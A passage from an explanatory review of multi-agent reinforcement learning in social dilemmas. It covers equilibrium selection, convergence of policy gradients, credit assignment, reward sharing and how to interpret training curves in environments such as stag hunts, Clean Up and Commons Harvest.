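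Peysakhovich and Lerer also found that outcomes depended on early behaviour in grid worlds. In one, two agents could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. Agents playing randomly often picked mature plants, and having one prosocial agent helped. In another, a stag chased the nearest agent, which tended to step on the stag alone before its partner arrived. Even a prosocial agent then learned to avoid the stag unless its partner was also prosocial.

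### What convergence theory promises

The spiral describes two-action games, but Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, give a more general theory of learning near an equilibrium. They study games with finitely many states and actions, in which each agent's policy is a table giving the probability of each action in each state. They call an equilibrium stable if, at every nearby set of policies, the agents' combined gradient has a component pointing back towards it. With suitable step sizes, runs that start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired.

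The squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√n over n episodes, given a slightly stronger condition on the gradient and a suitable schedule of step sizes. Equilibria in which every agent acts deterministically generally attract learners even more strongly. Learning reaches them in a finite number of updates, despite noisy gradient estimates, with a small change to how the algorithm keeps probabilities between 0 and 1.

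In their setting, a joint policy is a full Nash equilibrium if no agent can improve its return by following its gradient, even in games with many states. The proof assumes that every state has some chance of occurring under every policy. The setting and this assumption may not hold when agents use neural networks or stop visiting some states.

This theory guarantees nothing about the quality of the equilibrium. In the middle zone of the worked game, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy the conditions for convergence, so a pair of agents that starts close to mutual defection will very probably stay there. The theory also doesn't predict which equilibrium a run will reach if it starts far from both, or how often runs will reach each one.

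### How often plain policy gradient reaches cooperation

In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary policy gradient reaches cooperation in a stag hunt where each policy is a single probability. It reached cooperation from 27% of the starting points on a 21-by-21 grid of joint policies. A separate set of 100 random seeds also gave 27%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 36%. Meta-MAPG, a 2021 method that corrects each update for how the partner will learn, reached cooperation more often.

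The learning rate did not cause the low figure. When Shcherbinin and colleagues scaled it so that the early updates were on average as large as those of Meta-MAPG, the share was still 27.2%. The worked game suggests a reason, which is that if both agents take very small steps, doubling the learning rate only moves them along the same path twice as fast, and they end up in the same place. The 27% figure is specific to one payoff matrix, and a stag hunt with a milder penalty for hunting alone would have a larger cooperative basin.

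In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in only 8 of 100 runs (interval 4% to 15%). Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the agents respond to each other's behaviour, and few randomly chosen policies respond strongly enough to sustain it.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a threshold for when an agent gains by cooperating more. In the game it studies, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. A policy consists of two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the partner has cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner has defected. The first minus the second, r, measures how strongly the agent reciprocates. If an agent cooperates one more time per hundred rounds, its partner responds by cooperating r more times per hundred.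 The agent loses c and gains br, so it comes out ahead only if the partner's r is above c/b.

This threshold plays the same role as p* in the one-shot game. At c/b = 1/2, with both probabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, only one partner in eight reciprocates strongly enough to make more cooperation worthwhile, and both agents do so in one pair in 64. Scarce reciprocity may explain why the 8% figure is so low, although that figure comes from a different, finite version of the game and isn't directly comparable.

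### When the payoff matrix predicts the wrong outcome

Calculating p* for a grid world requires treating "hunt" and "forage" as single actions. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, describe a case where this fails. They trained independent PPO agents in eight versions of a small grid-world stag hunt, with five runs of each. Each agent received a reward of 25 for catching the stag together, 2 for a plant, and −1 for meeting the stag alone. In three of the four versions where the stag moved at random, the agents settled on foraging, with a combined reward of about 4 instead of the 50 available from hunting.

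Yasir and colleagues trained new pairs of agents without any reward for plants, then restored that reward, and the pairs kept earning well above the foraging level. The researchers then tested the hunting and foraging policies in different pairings. Two hunters earned between 8 and 15 each, two foragers earned about 2 each, and a hunter paired with a forager earned less than 1.

Those payoffs form a stag hunt in which hunting is the risk-dominant equilibrium by the usual test, although Yasir and colleagues describe foraging as risk-dominant. The measured payoffs give a p* between 0.10 and 0.19, so hunting would be the better choice even if four partners in five foraged. Doubt about whether a trained partner will hunt therefore cannot explain the result.

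But both agents started by moving randomly, so neither had a trained hunter as a partner. Two randomly moving agents seldom land on a randomly moving stag at the same moment. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward. It did about as badly in the same three versions, even though a single controller faces no uncertainty about a partner's behaviour. Much of the failure therefore probably came from the difficulty of finding a successful hunt. Similarly, agents in the earlier 2017 experiments never learned to hunt a stag that ran away from them, even when the penalty for meeting it alone was moderate.

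*Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, October 2026) maps the basins of attraction in a game where agents adjust how much they explore, rather than simply choosing between cooperating and defecting. Two foragers start at one end of a line, where they know of a reward of 1 per step. A larger reward R lies undiscovered at distance d. Foragers at the same site split its reward. Each forager moves at random with a probability that is fixed during a game, called its exploration rate. After each game, it changes this rate slightly if a neighbouring rate would have earned it more, regardless of the effect on the other forager.

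With R = 2.1 and d = 4, the best stable outcome for the pair has one forager exploring and the other staying at the known reward. If both explore, they often share the distant site, where each gets 1.05, only just more than the 1 available at home. Both exploring is still a Nash equilibrium. It earns 84% of the best stable outcome's collective payoff, and the foragers reach it from 83% of starting pairs.

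When Wolfe and Plotkin changed the distance and the reward, the basins of attraction shifted markedly, but the same three kinds of outcome were stable in all four settings they mapped: both foragers stay, both explore, or one stays and the other explores. At any distance of 2 or more, two foragers that never explore are at a local optimum, even when a much higher exploration rate would bring more reward. This is because a little exploration takes time away from the known reward and rarely reaches the distant one. Small-step learning in this game can therefore stop at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, which cannot happen in a one-shot game with two actions.

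### Unequal learning rates and sampling noise

Speeding up only one agent's learning changes the basins, but speeding up both equally does not, as long as the steps are small. In the worked game, if one agent starts above p* and the other below, the outcome depends on which is farther from p*, with the slower learner's distance given more weight. If one agent learns four times as fast as the other, its distance counts half as much.

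For instance, suppose that at s = 0.7 one agent starts by cooperating 70% of the time and the other 20%. With equal learning rates, both end up defecting, because their average cooperation rate is below 50%. If the second agent learns four times as fast, both end up cooperating, because the second agent's cooperation rate rises quickly while the first agent's has barely begun to fall.

Wolfe and Plotkin found a much larger effect of the same kind in a population of 2,500 learners playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each trained only on its own payoff. When all had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, still averaging 0.2, it ended close to generous tit-for-tat, a policy that always cooperates after the other player cooperates and sometimes cooperates after a defection. Payoffs in the population with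 varied rates were nearly as high as the game allows.

In both populations, the agents first stopped forgiving defections, and many also stopped returning cooperation. In the population with varied learning rates, slow learners that had started out as strong reciprocators kept most of their reciprocity through this collapse, and enough of them remained to make cooperation profitable for the others. To test this explanation, Wolfe and Plotkin swapped the two populations' learning rates after the collapse. Each population's outcome stayed the same, so from then on the outcome depended on the surviving reciprocators rather than the variation in learning rates.

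Adding small random disturbances to each update also led a population with uniform learning rates to approach generous tit-for-tat. An isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in defection, and in populations of ten, varied learning rates produced cooperation in only some runs across much of the range of payoffs tested. The population result may therefore not apply to experiments with two agents, or even seven.

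Policy-gradient agents have a source of noise built in, because they estimate each gradient from a limited sample of episodes. A higher learning rate amplifies it. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, studied populations of 1,000 agents in which two partners stayed together only if both had cooperated. Otherwise the agent drew a new partner at random. With two rounds per episode, the average pressure towards cooperation has the sign of

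b × (the variance of cooperation rates in the population) − 2c,

where b is the benefit that a cooperator gives its partner and c is the cost of cooperating.

If all agents start with a cooperation rate of 50%, there is no variance between them. Keeping a partner is then worth no more than drawing a new one, and the average update favours defection. At low learning rates, the population followed that average update towards defection. At higher learning rates, sampling noise made the policies diverge until some agents were much better partners than others, and a cluster of cooperators formed. Noise helped only because partner selection rewarded these differences. Defection took over when agents always kept their partner or always changed.

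### Inferior equilibria under a fully shared reward

A team reward removes any conflict of interest between agents, but it does not always remove the bad equilibrium, as the 2017 stag hunts show. Common training methods can also make it hard for agents to leave the equilibria that remain.

Researchers often train a team by giving every agent the same policy network. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about such teams when their members have interchangeable roles and receive the same reward. If no small change to the shared policy improves the team's reward, then no single agent can improve it by changing only its own policy, however large the change.

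The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one agent could raise the team's reward by switching to some action, and let all n agents shift a tiny probability ε towards that action. The chance that exactly one agent switches is about nε, while the chance that two or more do is of order ε², which is far smaller. Any harm from several agents switching at once is therefore too rare to cancel the gain, so the small shared change improves the reward. This contradicts the assumption that no small change could improve the shared policy.

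Emmons and colleagues illustrate the result with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both choose the same group. If the taxis share a policy that doesn't distinguish between them, the best policy is for each to choose by coin toss, which earns the team 1.5 on average. As long as one taxi keeps choosing this way, the team still averages 1.5 whatever the other does. Retraining one taxi alone therefore doesn't help, and both have to change for the team to reach 2.

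This equilibrium is fragile if the taxis have separate policies. Once one of them slightly favours going home, the other does better by going to work, and their policies move apart towards the optimum. Deterministic equilibria are more stable. In another example, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. Robots that share a policy and try for the second arrangement succeed at most 39% of the time, so their best shared policy is to choose a. Separate policies don't help if the robots learn in small steps, because any robot that begins to try b or c only lowers the team's reward.

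The theorem assumes that learning has reached a local optimum and that agents can freely adjust the probability of each complete plan of action, which a neural network may not allow. It also does not show how often learners end up at a poor local optimum. To measure this, Emmons and colleagues generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, and searched for good shared policies from random starting points. They used a standard optimiser and a model of how populations shift towards successful strategies. A single run found the best known solution up to 93% of the time in small games with random payoffs, but as little as 24% of the time in some larger games and games of pure coordination. The best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time.

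## Why agents also stall when their incentives favour something better

Agents can miss a better behaviour because they rarely encounter it, as probably happened in the grid-world stag hunt of Yasir and colleagues. Reward sharing may not help much with this, and it can make learning harder because each agent's reward then depends more on what the others do.

Many of these failures involve credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action caused a later reward. This is hard for a single agent because hundreds of actions may come between the two. In a group, another agent may also have taken the action that caused the reward. Du and colleagues note that agents have trouble distinguishing a teammate's exploration from random events in the environment, especially when they see only part of what their teammates do.

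### Mushrooms that pay off later

Externality Mushrooms, one of the environments in the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, has five agents and four kinds of mushroom. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among the four that did not eat it. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

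Eating green mushrooms can serve an agent's own interest, even though a red mushroom gives it an immediate reward of 1 and a green one only 0.4. An agent earns 0.4 from every green mushroom that anybody eats, but nothing from the red mushrooms that others eat. If the five agents ate 100 mushrooms in equal shares, each would earn 40 if the mushrooms were all green and 20 if they were all red. Eating green mushrooms also makes more of them grow for co-players to eat, and the agent profits when they do. Willis and colleagues found that agents generally earned more individual reward with policies that ate more green mushrooms.

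PPO agents trained with all five players from the start did not discover this and ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the delay, since the benefit of eating a green mushroom arrives many steps later. Agents learned to eat green mushrooms when the researchers instead began with one player and gradually added the others. A lone agent gets the full reward of 2 from a green mushroom. With two players it gets 1, the same as from a red one, and with three it gets 0.67. By the time green mushrooms give less immediate reward than red ones, the agents already eat them and receive the later benefits.

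Willis and colleagues call the red-eating outcome an equilibrium, but their results suggest that an agent could earn more by changing only its own policy. If so, the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. The comparison also does not isolate delay as the cause, because the agents trained by adding players one at a time may have had more training in total.

When Willis and colleagues then lowered s for the gradually trained agents, the collective return fell slightly. Those agents already ate green mushrooms, so they had little to gain from sharing, but agents stuck on red mushrooms might have gained a lot. Under the mixed reward, an agent's training reward is s for eating a red mushroom and still 0.4 for a green one, so when s is below 0.4 the green mushroom gives the larger immediate reward. Guo and colleagues trained agents directly at each weighting in their own version of the environment,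 and the collective return rose from 232 with the individual reward to 415 with partial sharing.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) describes the same benefit of sharing more generally. In its example, visiting one place makes a reward r available at another. An agent on its own gets nothing for visiting the first place, but in a team of n it immediately gets at least r/n if a teammate is collecting at the second. Cleaning the river in Clean Up has a similar structure. Sharing can therefore make credit assignment easier for actions that mainly help others.

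### Joint actions that exploration rarely finds

When several agents must do the right thing at the same moment, random exploration produces few successes to learn from. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) shows that in a simple cooperative game with sparse rewards, where N agents each choose between two actions, the probability that a policy-gradient step goes in the right direction falls exponentially with N. If a group earns a reward only when every agent picks action A, and each agent starts by choosing at random, two agents succeed in one episode out of 4, five agents in one out of 32, and ten agents in one out of 1,024.

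In the 2017 game, the variance of the gradient estimate falls as the number of agents grows. Low variance does not prove that agents are learning well, because estimates that are almost always zero also vary little.

Failed attempts can also reduce an agent's reward, as they do for a hunter who goes after the stag alone. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a further difficulty, the alter-exploration problem. One agent's exploratory actions change what the others experience, and the others may adapt too abruptly and move towards a worse equilibrium.

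OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in April 2019, also had exploration problems. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents given a new action sometimes quickly learned never to use it, and so never found the few situations in which it helped. At one stage, all five agents also preferred to move around the map together. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up resources elsewhere, and the researchers regarded it as a local optimum. In response, they assigned agents to different parts of the map and penalised them for leaving, but a later comparison showed little benefit.

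### One key for two doors

In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) built a task in which agents fail even though they lose nothing by helping. Two agents share a four-by-four grid with one key and two locked doors, one for each agent. An agent sees only the nine squares around it. It can move forward, turn, pick up the key, drop it or open its door. An episode ends when both doors are open, or after 150 steps. The researchers call this the Manitokan task, after the practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains of leaving goods at effigies for others to use.

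In the version that Malenfant and Richards published in 2026, an agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1 once both doors are open. The pair can earn 3 in total, but only 0.5 if the first agent keeps the key. After opening its door, an agent has no further use for the key, so it loses nothing by dropping it. The extra reward comes only if the other agent then finds the key and reaches its own door. Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key a hidden gift because an agent that finds it can't tell whether its partner left it there.

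They tested nine algorithms, all with a form of memory in the policy network:

- independent PPO and a plain policy-gradient method, which train each agent separately;
- MAPPO, a version of PPO that estimates future rewards from all the agents' information;
- COMA, which compares an agent's action with the alternatives it had;
- VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which divide an estimate of the team's return among its members;
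- MAVEN, which is designed to explore more thoroughly, and SAF, which lets agents communicate.

Each algorithm had ten seeds, and each seed ran 32 copies of the environment in parallel for 10,000 episodes.

Agents trained with any of the nine algorithms ended up opening both doors in at most a few per cent of episodes, less often than agents that acted at random. MAPPO and SAF agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key. Agents trained with VDN, QMIX, QTRAN or MAVEN stopped dropping it altogether, and either held on to it or avoided it.

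Learning may suppress key-dropping before it becomes useful. An agent that drops the key before opening its door delays or loses its own 0.5 reward, and dropping it afterwards earns nothing until the partner has learned to use the key. But once both agents can find the key and open their doors, either could earn more by dropping the key after use, so keeping it is not an equilibrium. Single agents trained with PPO or plain policy gradient learned to fetch a key and open a door, so the basic skill is not the obstacle.

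Malenfant and Richards first told agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open. All four algorithms they tested this way still did worse than a random policy. They then gave each agent its own last action as an extra input. MAPPO, QMIX and COMA still failed, but plain policy gradient did much better than random, with success rates that varied greatly but were in the tens of per cent.

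The extra input probably helped because it let the network remember, when the reward arrived later, that the agent had dropped the key. One past action was enough, but when the researchers instead supplied the last eight actions in scrambled order, success fell almost to zero, so the agents depended on the order of events. The failure of PPO-based agents remains unexplained. Malenfant and Richards suspect PPO's limit on each update, which may work poorly when the reward changes as the partner learns.

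They also removed each reward in turn from the agents that had succeeded. With only the reward for opening its own door, each agent tried to reach the key first, and the pair never succeeded together. With only the collective reward, the agents succeeded much less often, even though their interests were identical. The agents had learned to use the key because of the individual reward. Without it, they had to complete the entire sequence by chance before they received any reward.

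### Noise from other agents' rewards

A shared reward rises and falls for reasons that have nothing to do with a given agent's actions. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let r be the ratio of a co-player's weight to the agent's own, and suppose that the n agents' returns vary independently from episode to episode, with equal variance. Dividing the mixed reward by s rescales everything equally, and leaves the agent's own return plus r times the sum of the others' returns. The variance of the training reward is then

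1 + (n − 1)r²

times what it would be with the individual reward. To measure an action's effect on its own return equally well, an agent needs about that many times as many episodes. With seven agents, the factor is 1.4 at a ratio of 0.25, 2.5 at 0.5 and 7 under the team reward. Noise grows with the square of the ratio, so a little sharing costs little.

*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives a similar formula for the variance of each agent's gradient estimate when rewards depend on everyone's actions. With n agents, the variance is roughly the noise from the agent's own exploration plus n − 1 times the noise from another agent's. Experiments in a congestion game confirmed that the variance grows in proportion to the number of agents. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) derives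 an upper bound that grows at about the same rate. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses the case where the team gets only one reward, at the end of an episode. Each agent then has to separate the contribution of each of its actions from those of its other actions and its teammates' actions.

More noise does not necessarily worsen learning in practice. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested this in teams of language-model agents. It compared the shared reward with an estimate of how much the result would change without one agent's contribution. For one role in the team, the ratio of the estimate's noise to the shared reward's noise was 0.41 with three agents and 0.09 with nine.

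The nine-agent teams contained copies of the same agent that had the same starting weights, prompts and rewards but learned from different signals. The copy that used the removal estimate did better than the one that used the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. This is good evidence that noise itself slows learning, because luck affected both copies equally. In teams of three, a different low-noise signal brought no improvement, but there the shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy. Noise may therefore be a serious obstacle mainly in larger groups.

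### Lazy agents

Under a team reward, an agent can stop contributing and still receive rewards that its teammates earn. Researchers call this the lazy-agent problem. Despite the name, a team reward gives the agent no incentive to free-ride, because when its work would have helped, idling lowers its own reward as much as everyone else's.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains how laziness can arise anyway. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's exploration may get in its way and lower the shared reward. The second agent then learns to do nothing. The 2023 survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a football team that trains on the number of goals it scores. A weaker player whose shots succeed less often than a teammate's learns not to shoot. That may be the best choice for the team at the time, but the player then gets no practice and never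 improves.

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest that agents may be lazy because they cannot tell whether they caused the team's reward. They estimated whether each agent's observations had a causal link to that reward and penalised the agents that seemed lazy. Team performance improved, which fits their explanation.

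An agent that earns nothing may still be contributing. In a recording of Clean Up by Willis and colleagues, one agent had become a full-time cleaner and ate no apples. Inactivity can also be useful. In Commons Harvest, their seven agents earned less in total under an approximate team reward than a single agent had earned alone. They would have done better if one had followed the single agent's policy while the other six waited in an empty corner. Under full sharing, every agent would have gained from this arrangement, but they didn't find it.

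In 2020, McKee and colleagues saw a variant of the problem in populations where every agent had a fully altruistic target angle of 90°. Most agents avoided earning rewards themselves, and a few collected most of the apples. In Clean Up, these populations had an average collective return of 564 and an equality score of 0.41, where 1 means equal rewards. Populations with varied targets averaging 75° earned 1,939, with an equality score of 0.87. In the harvesting game, the fully altruistic populations earned more than the varied ones (1,553 against 1,168), but their rewards were much less equal. Unlike agents with a team reward, these agents had an incentive to avoid earning, because their own rewards moved them away from their target angle.

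### Why the best weighting can lie in between

More sharing gives agents a better incentive to cooperate, but it also adds noise. Extending the earlier calculation shows when this trade-off makes an intermediate weighting best. Suppose seven agents each have two things to learn. One is a private skill, such as finding apples quickly, that raises an agent's own return by 1. The other is a cooperative act that lowers the agent's own return by 1 and raises the others' combined return by 4.

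After division by s, the skill changes the agent's training reward by 1 and the cooperative act changes it by 4r − 1. The table shows both changes divided by the noise, √(1 + 6r²), where the standard deviation of one agent's return is taken as 1. A larger number means the agent needs fewer episodes to learn the behaviour, and a negative number means the agent learns to avoid it.

| Ratio r | Private skill | Cooperative act |
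|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 1 (team reward) | 0.38 | 1.13 |

As agents share more of their rewards, the signal for cooperation keeps getting stronger, up to the full team reward, despite the extra noise. Only the private skill becomes harder to learn. Partial sharing should therefore work best when agents still have a lot to learn about earning their own rewards. The balance falls at 0.5 here only because of the numbers chosen.

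Guo and colleagues measured how the return varies with the ratio in their nine SocialJax environments, using independent PPO. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations.

| Environment | Individual reward | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 93 ± 1 | 162 ± 0 | 163 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
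| Harvest: Closed | 71 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 136 ± 27 | 292 ± 17 | 328 ± 14 | 342 ± 17 |
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 1260 ± 87 | 1780 ± 340 | 1310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 |
| Mushrooms | 232 ± 5 | 342 ± 65 | 415 ± 11 | 410 ± 11 | 398 ± 1 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |
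| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 ± 40 | 233 ± 48 | 260 ± 23 | 226 ± 12 | 227 ± 17 |

In Clean Up, agents earned nothing with the individual reward, 1,780 at a ratio of 0.5, and 970 with the team reward. Guo and colleagues think that keeping some individual reward made credit assignment easier, but they did not test this directly. Agents cleaned about as many river tiles with the team reward as at the best ratio (110 and 107), so the lower return probably didn't come from neglecting the river. Agents with the team reward may have harvested less efficiently, which would be consistent with the calculation above.

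Gift Refinement shows the opposite pattern. Its agents can give each other tokens, which become more valuable when given away. The return was 505 with the team reward but only 342 at a ratio of 0.75. Guo and colleagues suggest that the individual incentive to free-ride is unusually strong here. If so, even a small remaining preference for an agent's own reward does more harm than the extra noise.

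Five of the nine environments had their highest mean return with the team reward. The other four did best at 0.5, but full sharing greatly reduced the return only in Clean Up. Clean Up shows that full sharing can be harmful, but it is not typical of the suite.

Willis and colleagues also found their highest mean return in Clean Up at s = 0.25, which for seven agents is a ratio of 0.5. The mean was 4,613 there and 4,313 at s = 0.18, a difference that could easily be chance. They too suggest that keeping some self-interest helps with credit assignment and prevents laziness.

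### Team spirit in Dota 2

Berner and colleagues had dealt with the same trade-off when they trained OpenAI Five in 2018 and 2019. They gave each of the five agents on a team the reward

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward,

where τ is a setting they called team spirit. With five agents, this is the mixed reward with s = 1 − 0.8τ. They ultimately wanted agents to act for the whole team, which means τ = 1. But lower values reduced the noise in early training, so agents got a clearer signal about their own fighting skills.

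Berner and colleagues compared settings using a skill rating on which random play scores 0 and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. Agents with τ = 0 were the fastest to reach the lowest ratings, but agents with τ = 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. The researchers expected τ = 1 to do best later in training, but the comparison covered only the early part. They started both of their long training runs with τ = 0.3 and raised it to 0.8 in one and 1 in the other.

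The timing of sharing may also help explain why the two Clean Up results differ. Guo and colleagues trained agents at fixed ratios, and the return with the team reward was 46% below the best. Willis and colleagues started with agents that could already clean and harvest, then increased sharing in stages, and the mean return fell by only about 7% between s = 0.25 and s = 0.18. The environments also differ, but a high level of sharing may do less damage once agents have learned the basic skills.

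## What these outcomes look like in training curves

Conflicting incentives, rare successes and noisy rewards can all keep a group of agents from reaching the collective optimum. Researchers usually see this first in a training curve, and how much they can learn from the curve depends on what they plot and what they compare it with.

### What to plot

The main curve should show the collective return, calculated from the original rewards. The reward exchange used by Willis and colleagues leaves the group's total unchanged, but many other training rewards change it. If two agents each train on the sum of both rewards, for example, their training rewards add up to twice the collective return. A curve of training rewards would then jump when the researcher switched to the summed rewards, even if the agents behaved as before.

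The exploration rate also affects the training curve. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, studied 640 agents that learn where to move on a ring of 64 patches. All of the agents consume a resource, but only 448 produce it, and crowding reduces their reward. During training, the chance of a random move falls from 30% to 1%, which could change the return even if the agents learned nothing more. Zhang and Zhao therefore measured the return after they stopped the learning, with the chance of a random move kept at 1%.

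The collective return does not show how the agents divide it. In the worked game, mutual defection gives a total of 2, and one cooperator with one defector gives 3. A rise in the curve from 2 to 3 may therefore mean that one agent now receives −1 per game while the other receives 4. Plotting each agent's return separately would show this.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number adequately describes a group with mixed incentives. In their apple-harvesting game, agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. They tracked four measures:

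- efficiency, the collective return per time step;
- equality, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and falls as their returns diverge;
- sustainability, the average time within an episode at which agents collect rewards;
- peace, the average number of agents in play rather than removed by the beam.

It also helps to count cooperative acts directly. Guo and colleagues chose a count for each of their environments, such as the number of river tiles cleaned in Clean Up. With the individual reward, their agents cleaned about nine tiles but had a return of zero, probably because apples grow only if at least three agents clean. The count can therefore show some cooperation before the return does.

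In the harvesting environments, Guo and colleagues count the apples left standing. This measure is easier to misread, because the count also stays high when nobody harvests and the return is zero. In the open version, agents with a fully altruistic target angle left 38 apples and agents with the team reward left 24, but the altruistic agents' return was only 255, against 420 for the team-reward agents. Guo and colleagues suggest that altruistic agents sometimes leave apples for others to pick.

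### Reference lines

A plateau is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is a random policy. If a group's return falls below that baseline, its agents have learned behaviour that harms the group. Zhang and Zhao measured a collective return of 2,199 when all agents moved at random and 1,977 when all of them learned at the same rate. Splitting the return into its parts showed that the agents had crowded together without getting more of the resource. The benefit from the resource hardly changed (2,998 and 3,001), but the crowding penalty rose from 352 to 576.

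A return below the random line can have causes other than selfishness. The key-and-door agents of Malenfant and Richards did worse than random, although they gained nothing by keeping the key. A return above the line may also mean little, especially in tasks where random agents almost never cooperate. For language models, which are already trained, the natural baseline is the model's return before any training on the game.

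Another useful reference line is the return of a single agent alone in the environment. In Commons Harvest, a group whose total return is below this line is also below the collective optimum, since all but one of its agents could stay out of the way. Perolat and colleagues found that a lone agent's return rose steadily and that it learned a nearly optimal policy, so the difficulty came from the presence of other agents.

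The single-agent line is not a suitable reference in every environment. Willis and colleagues scaled the growth of apples and pollution in Clean Up to the number of agents, so a lone agent there faces different growth rates than a group does. In Coop Mining, an environment used by Guo and colleagues, a lone agent cannot mine gold because it takes at least two miners. A group above the single-agent line may also be far from the optimum.

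A run with the team reward shows what the same algorithm can learn when all agents have the same objective. If it ends much higher than a run with the individual reward, the algorithm can learn better behaviour, and conflicting incentives become the leading explanation for the gap. That explanation is not confirmed, because sharing rewards also changes how soon they arrive, as it does for green mushrooms. If both runs end low, the comparison is largely inconclusive, since the team reward may have removed the conflict but added too much noise.

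Partial reward sharing did much better than team reward in Clean Up, so the team-reward line does not mark the optimum. The highest return any method has reached is a better reference line, but it is also only a lower bound on the optimum. In small games, researchers can calculate the true optimum and the payoff of mutual defection, and a plateau is easiest to interpret when the plot shows both.

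### A rise followed by a joint fall

Overharvesting has the most recognisable curve. Before introducing reward sharing, Willis and colleagues trained agents in Commons Harvest on their individual rewards, starting with one agent and gradually adding more. Collective return stayed high in all five seeds with two to four agents, but collapsed with five to seven. Agents that took more apples earned more at first, but once all of them did so, the apples quickly ran out and every agent was worse off.

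Willis and colleagues attribute the collapse to each agent bearing a smaller share of the damage as the group grows. A rough calculation shows how this can produce a sharp limit on group size. Suppose an agent gains one apple by taking it too early, and the group loses L later apples, with the loss split equally among n agents. The agent loses L/n, so it benefits from taking the apple when n is greater than L. If L were 4.5, agents would hold back in a group of four but not in a group of five. In the actual environment, L varies with the state of the patch, and adding agents increases the harvesting pressure even if none becomes greedier.

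This shape can also appear when the number of agents stays fixed. In experiments by Perolat and colleagues (2017), agents began by wandering at random and eating whatever apples they met. Enough apples survived that the collective return was close to its highest level in training. After about 900 episodes, the agents had learned to harvest efficiently and the return fell steeply. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted randomly, and the apples were gone about halfway through an episode.

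Sustainability fell steadily before the collective return collapsed, because the agents were collecting their apples earlier and earlier in the episode. This decline was an early sign of the collapse that didn't show up in the collective return.

The return recovered from about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level, but peace fell at the same time. The agents had learned to remove each other with the beam, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment and gave the apples time to regrow. Without the measure of peace, the recovery could be mistaken for restraint. The 2019 paper *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* reports a similar fall and recovery with a different cause. In that study, some agents learned to imitate how sustainably the others harvested, which gave the others a reason to be less selfish.

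Comparing methods early in training can favour one whose rewards later fall. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the two baseline methods rose quickly in a harvesting game, peaked, and settled well below the peak. Agents with a built-in preference for altruism and fairness improved slowly throughout training and ended near the level of the baselines' peaks. Within a single episode, these agents collected reward at an almost constant rate to the end, while the baseline agents' rewards tailed off as they ran out of apples.

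### A drift to the payoff of mutual defection

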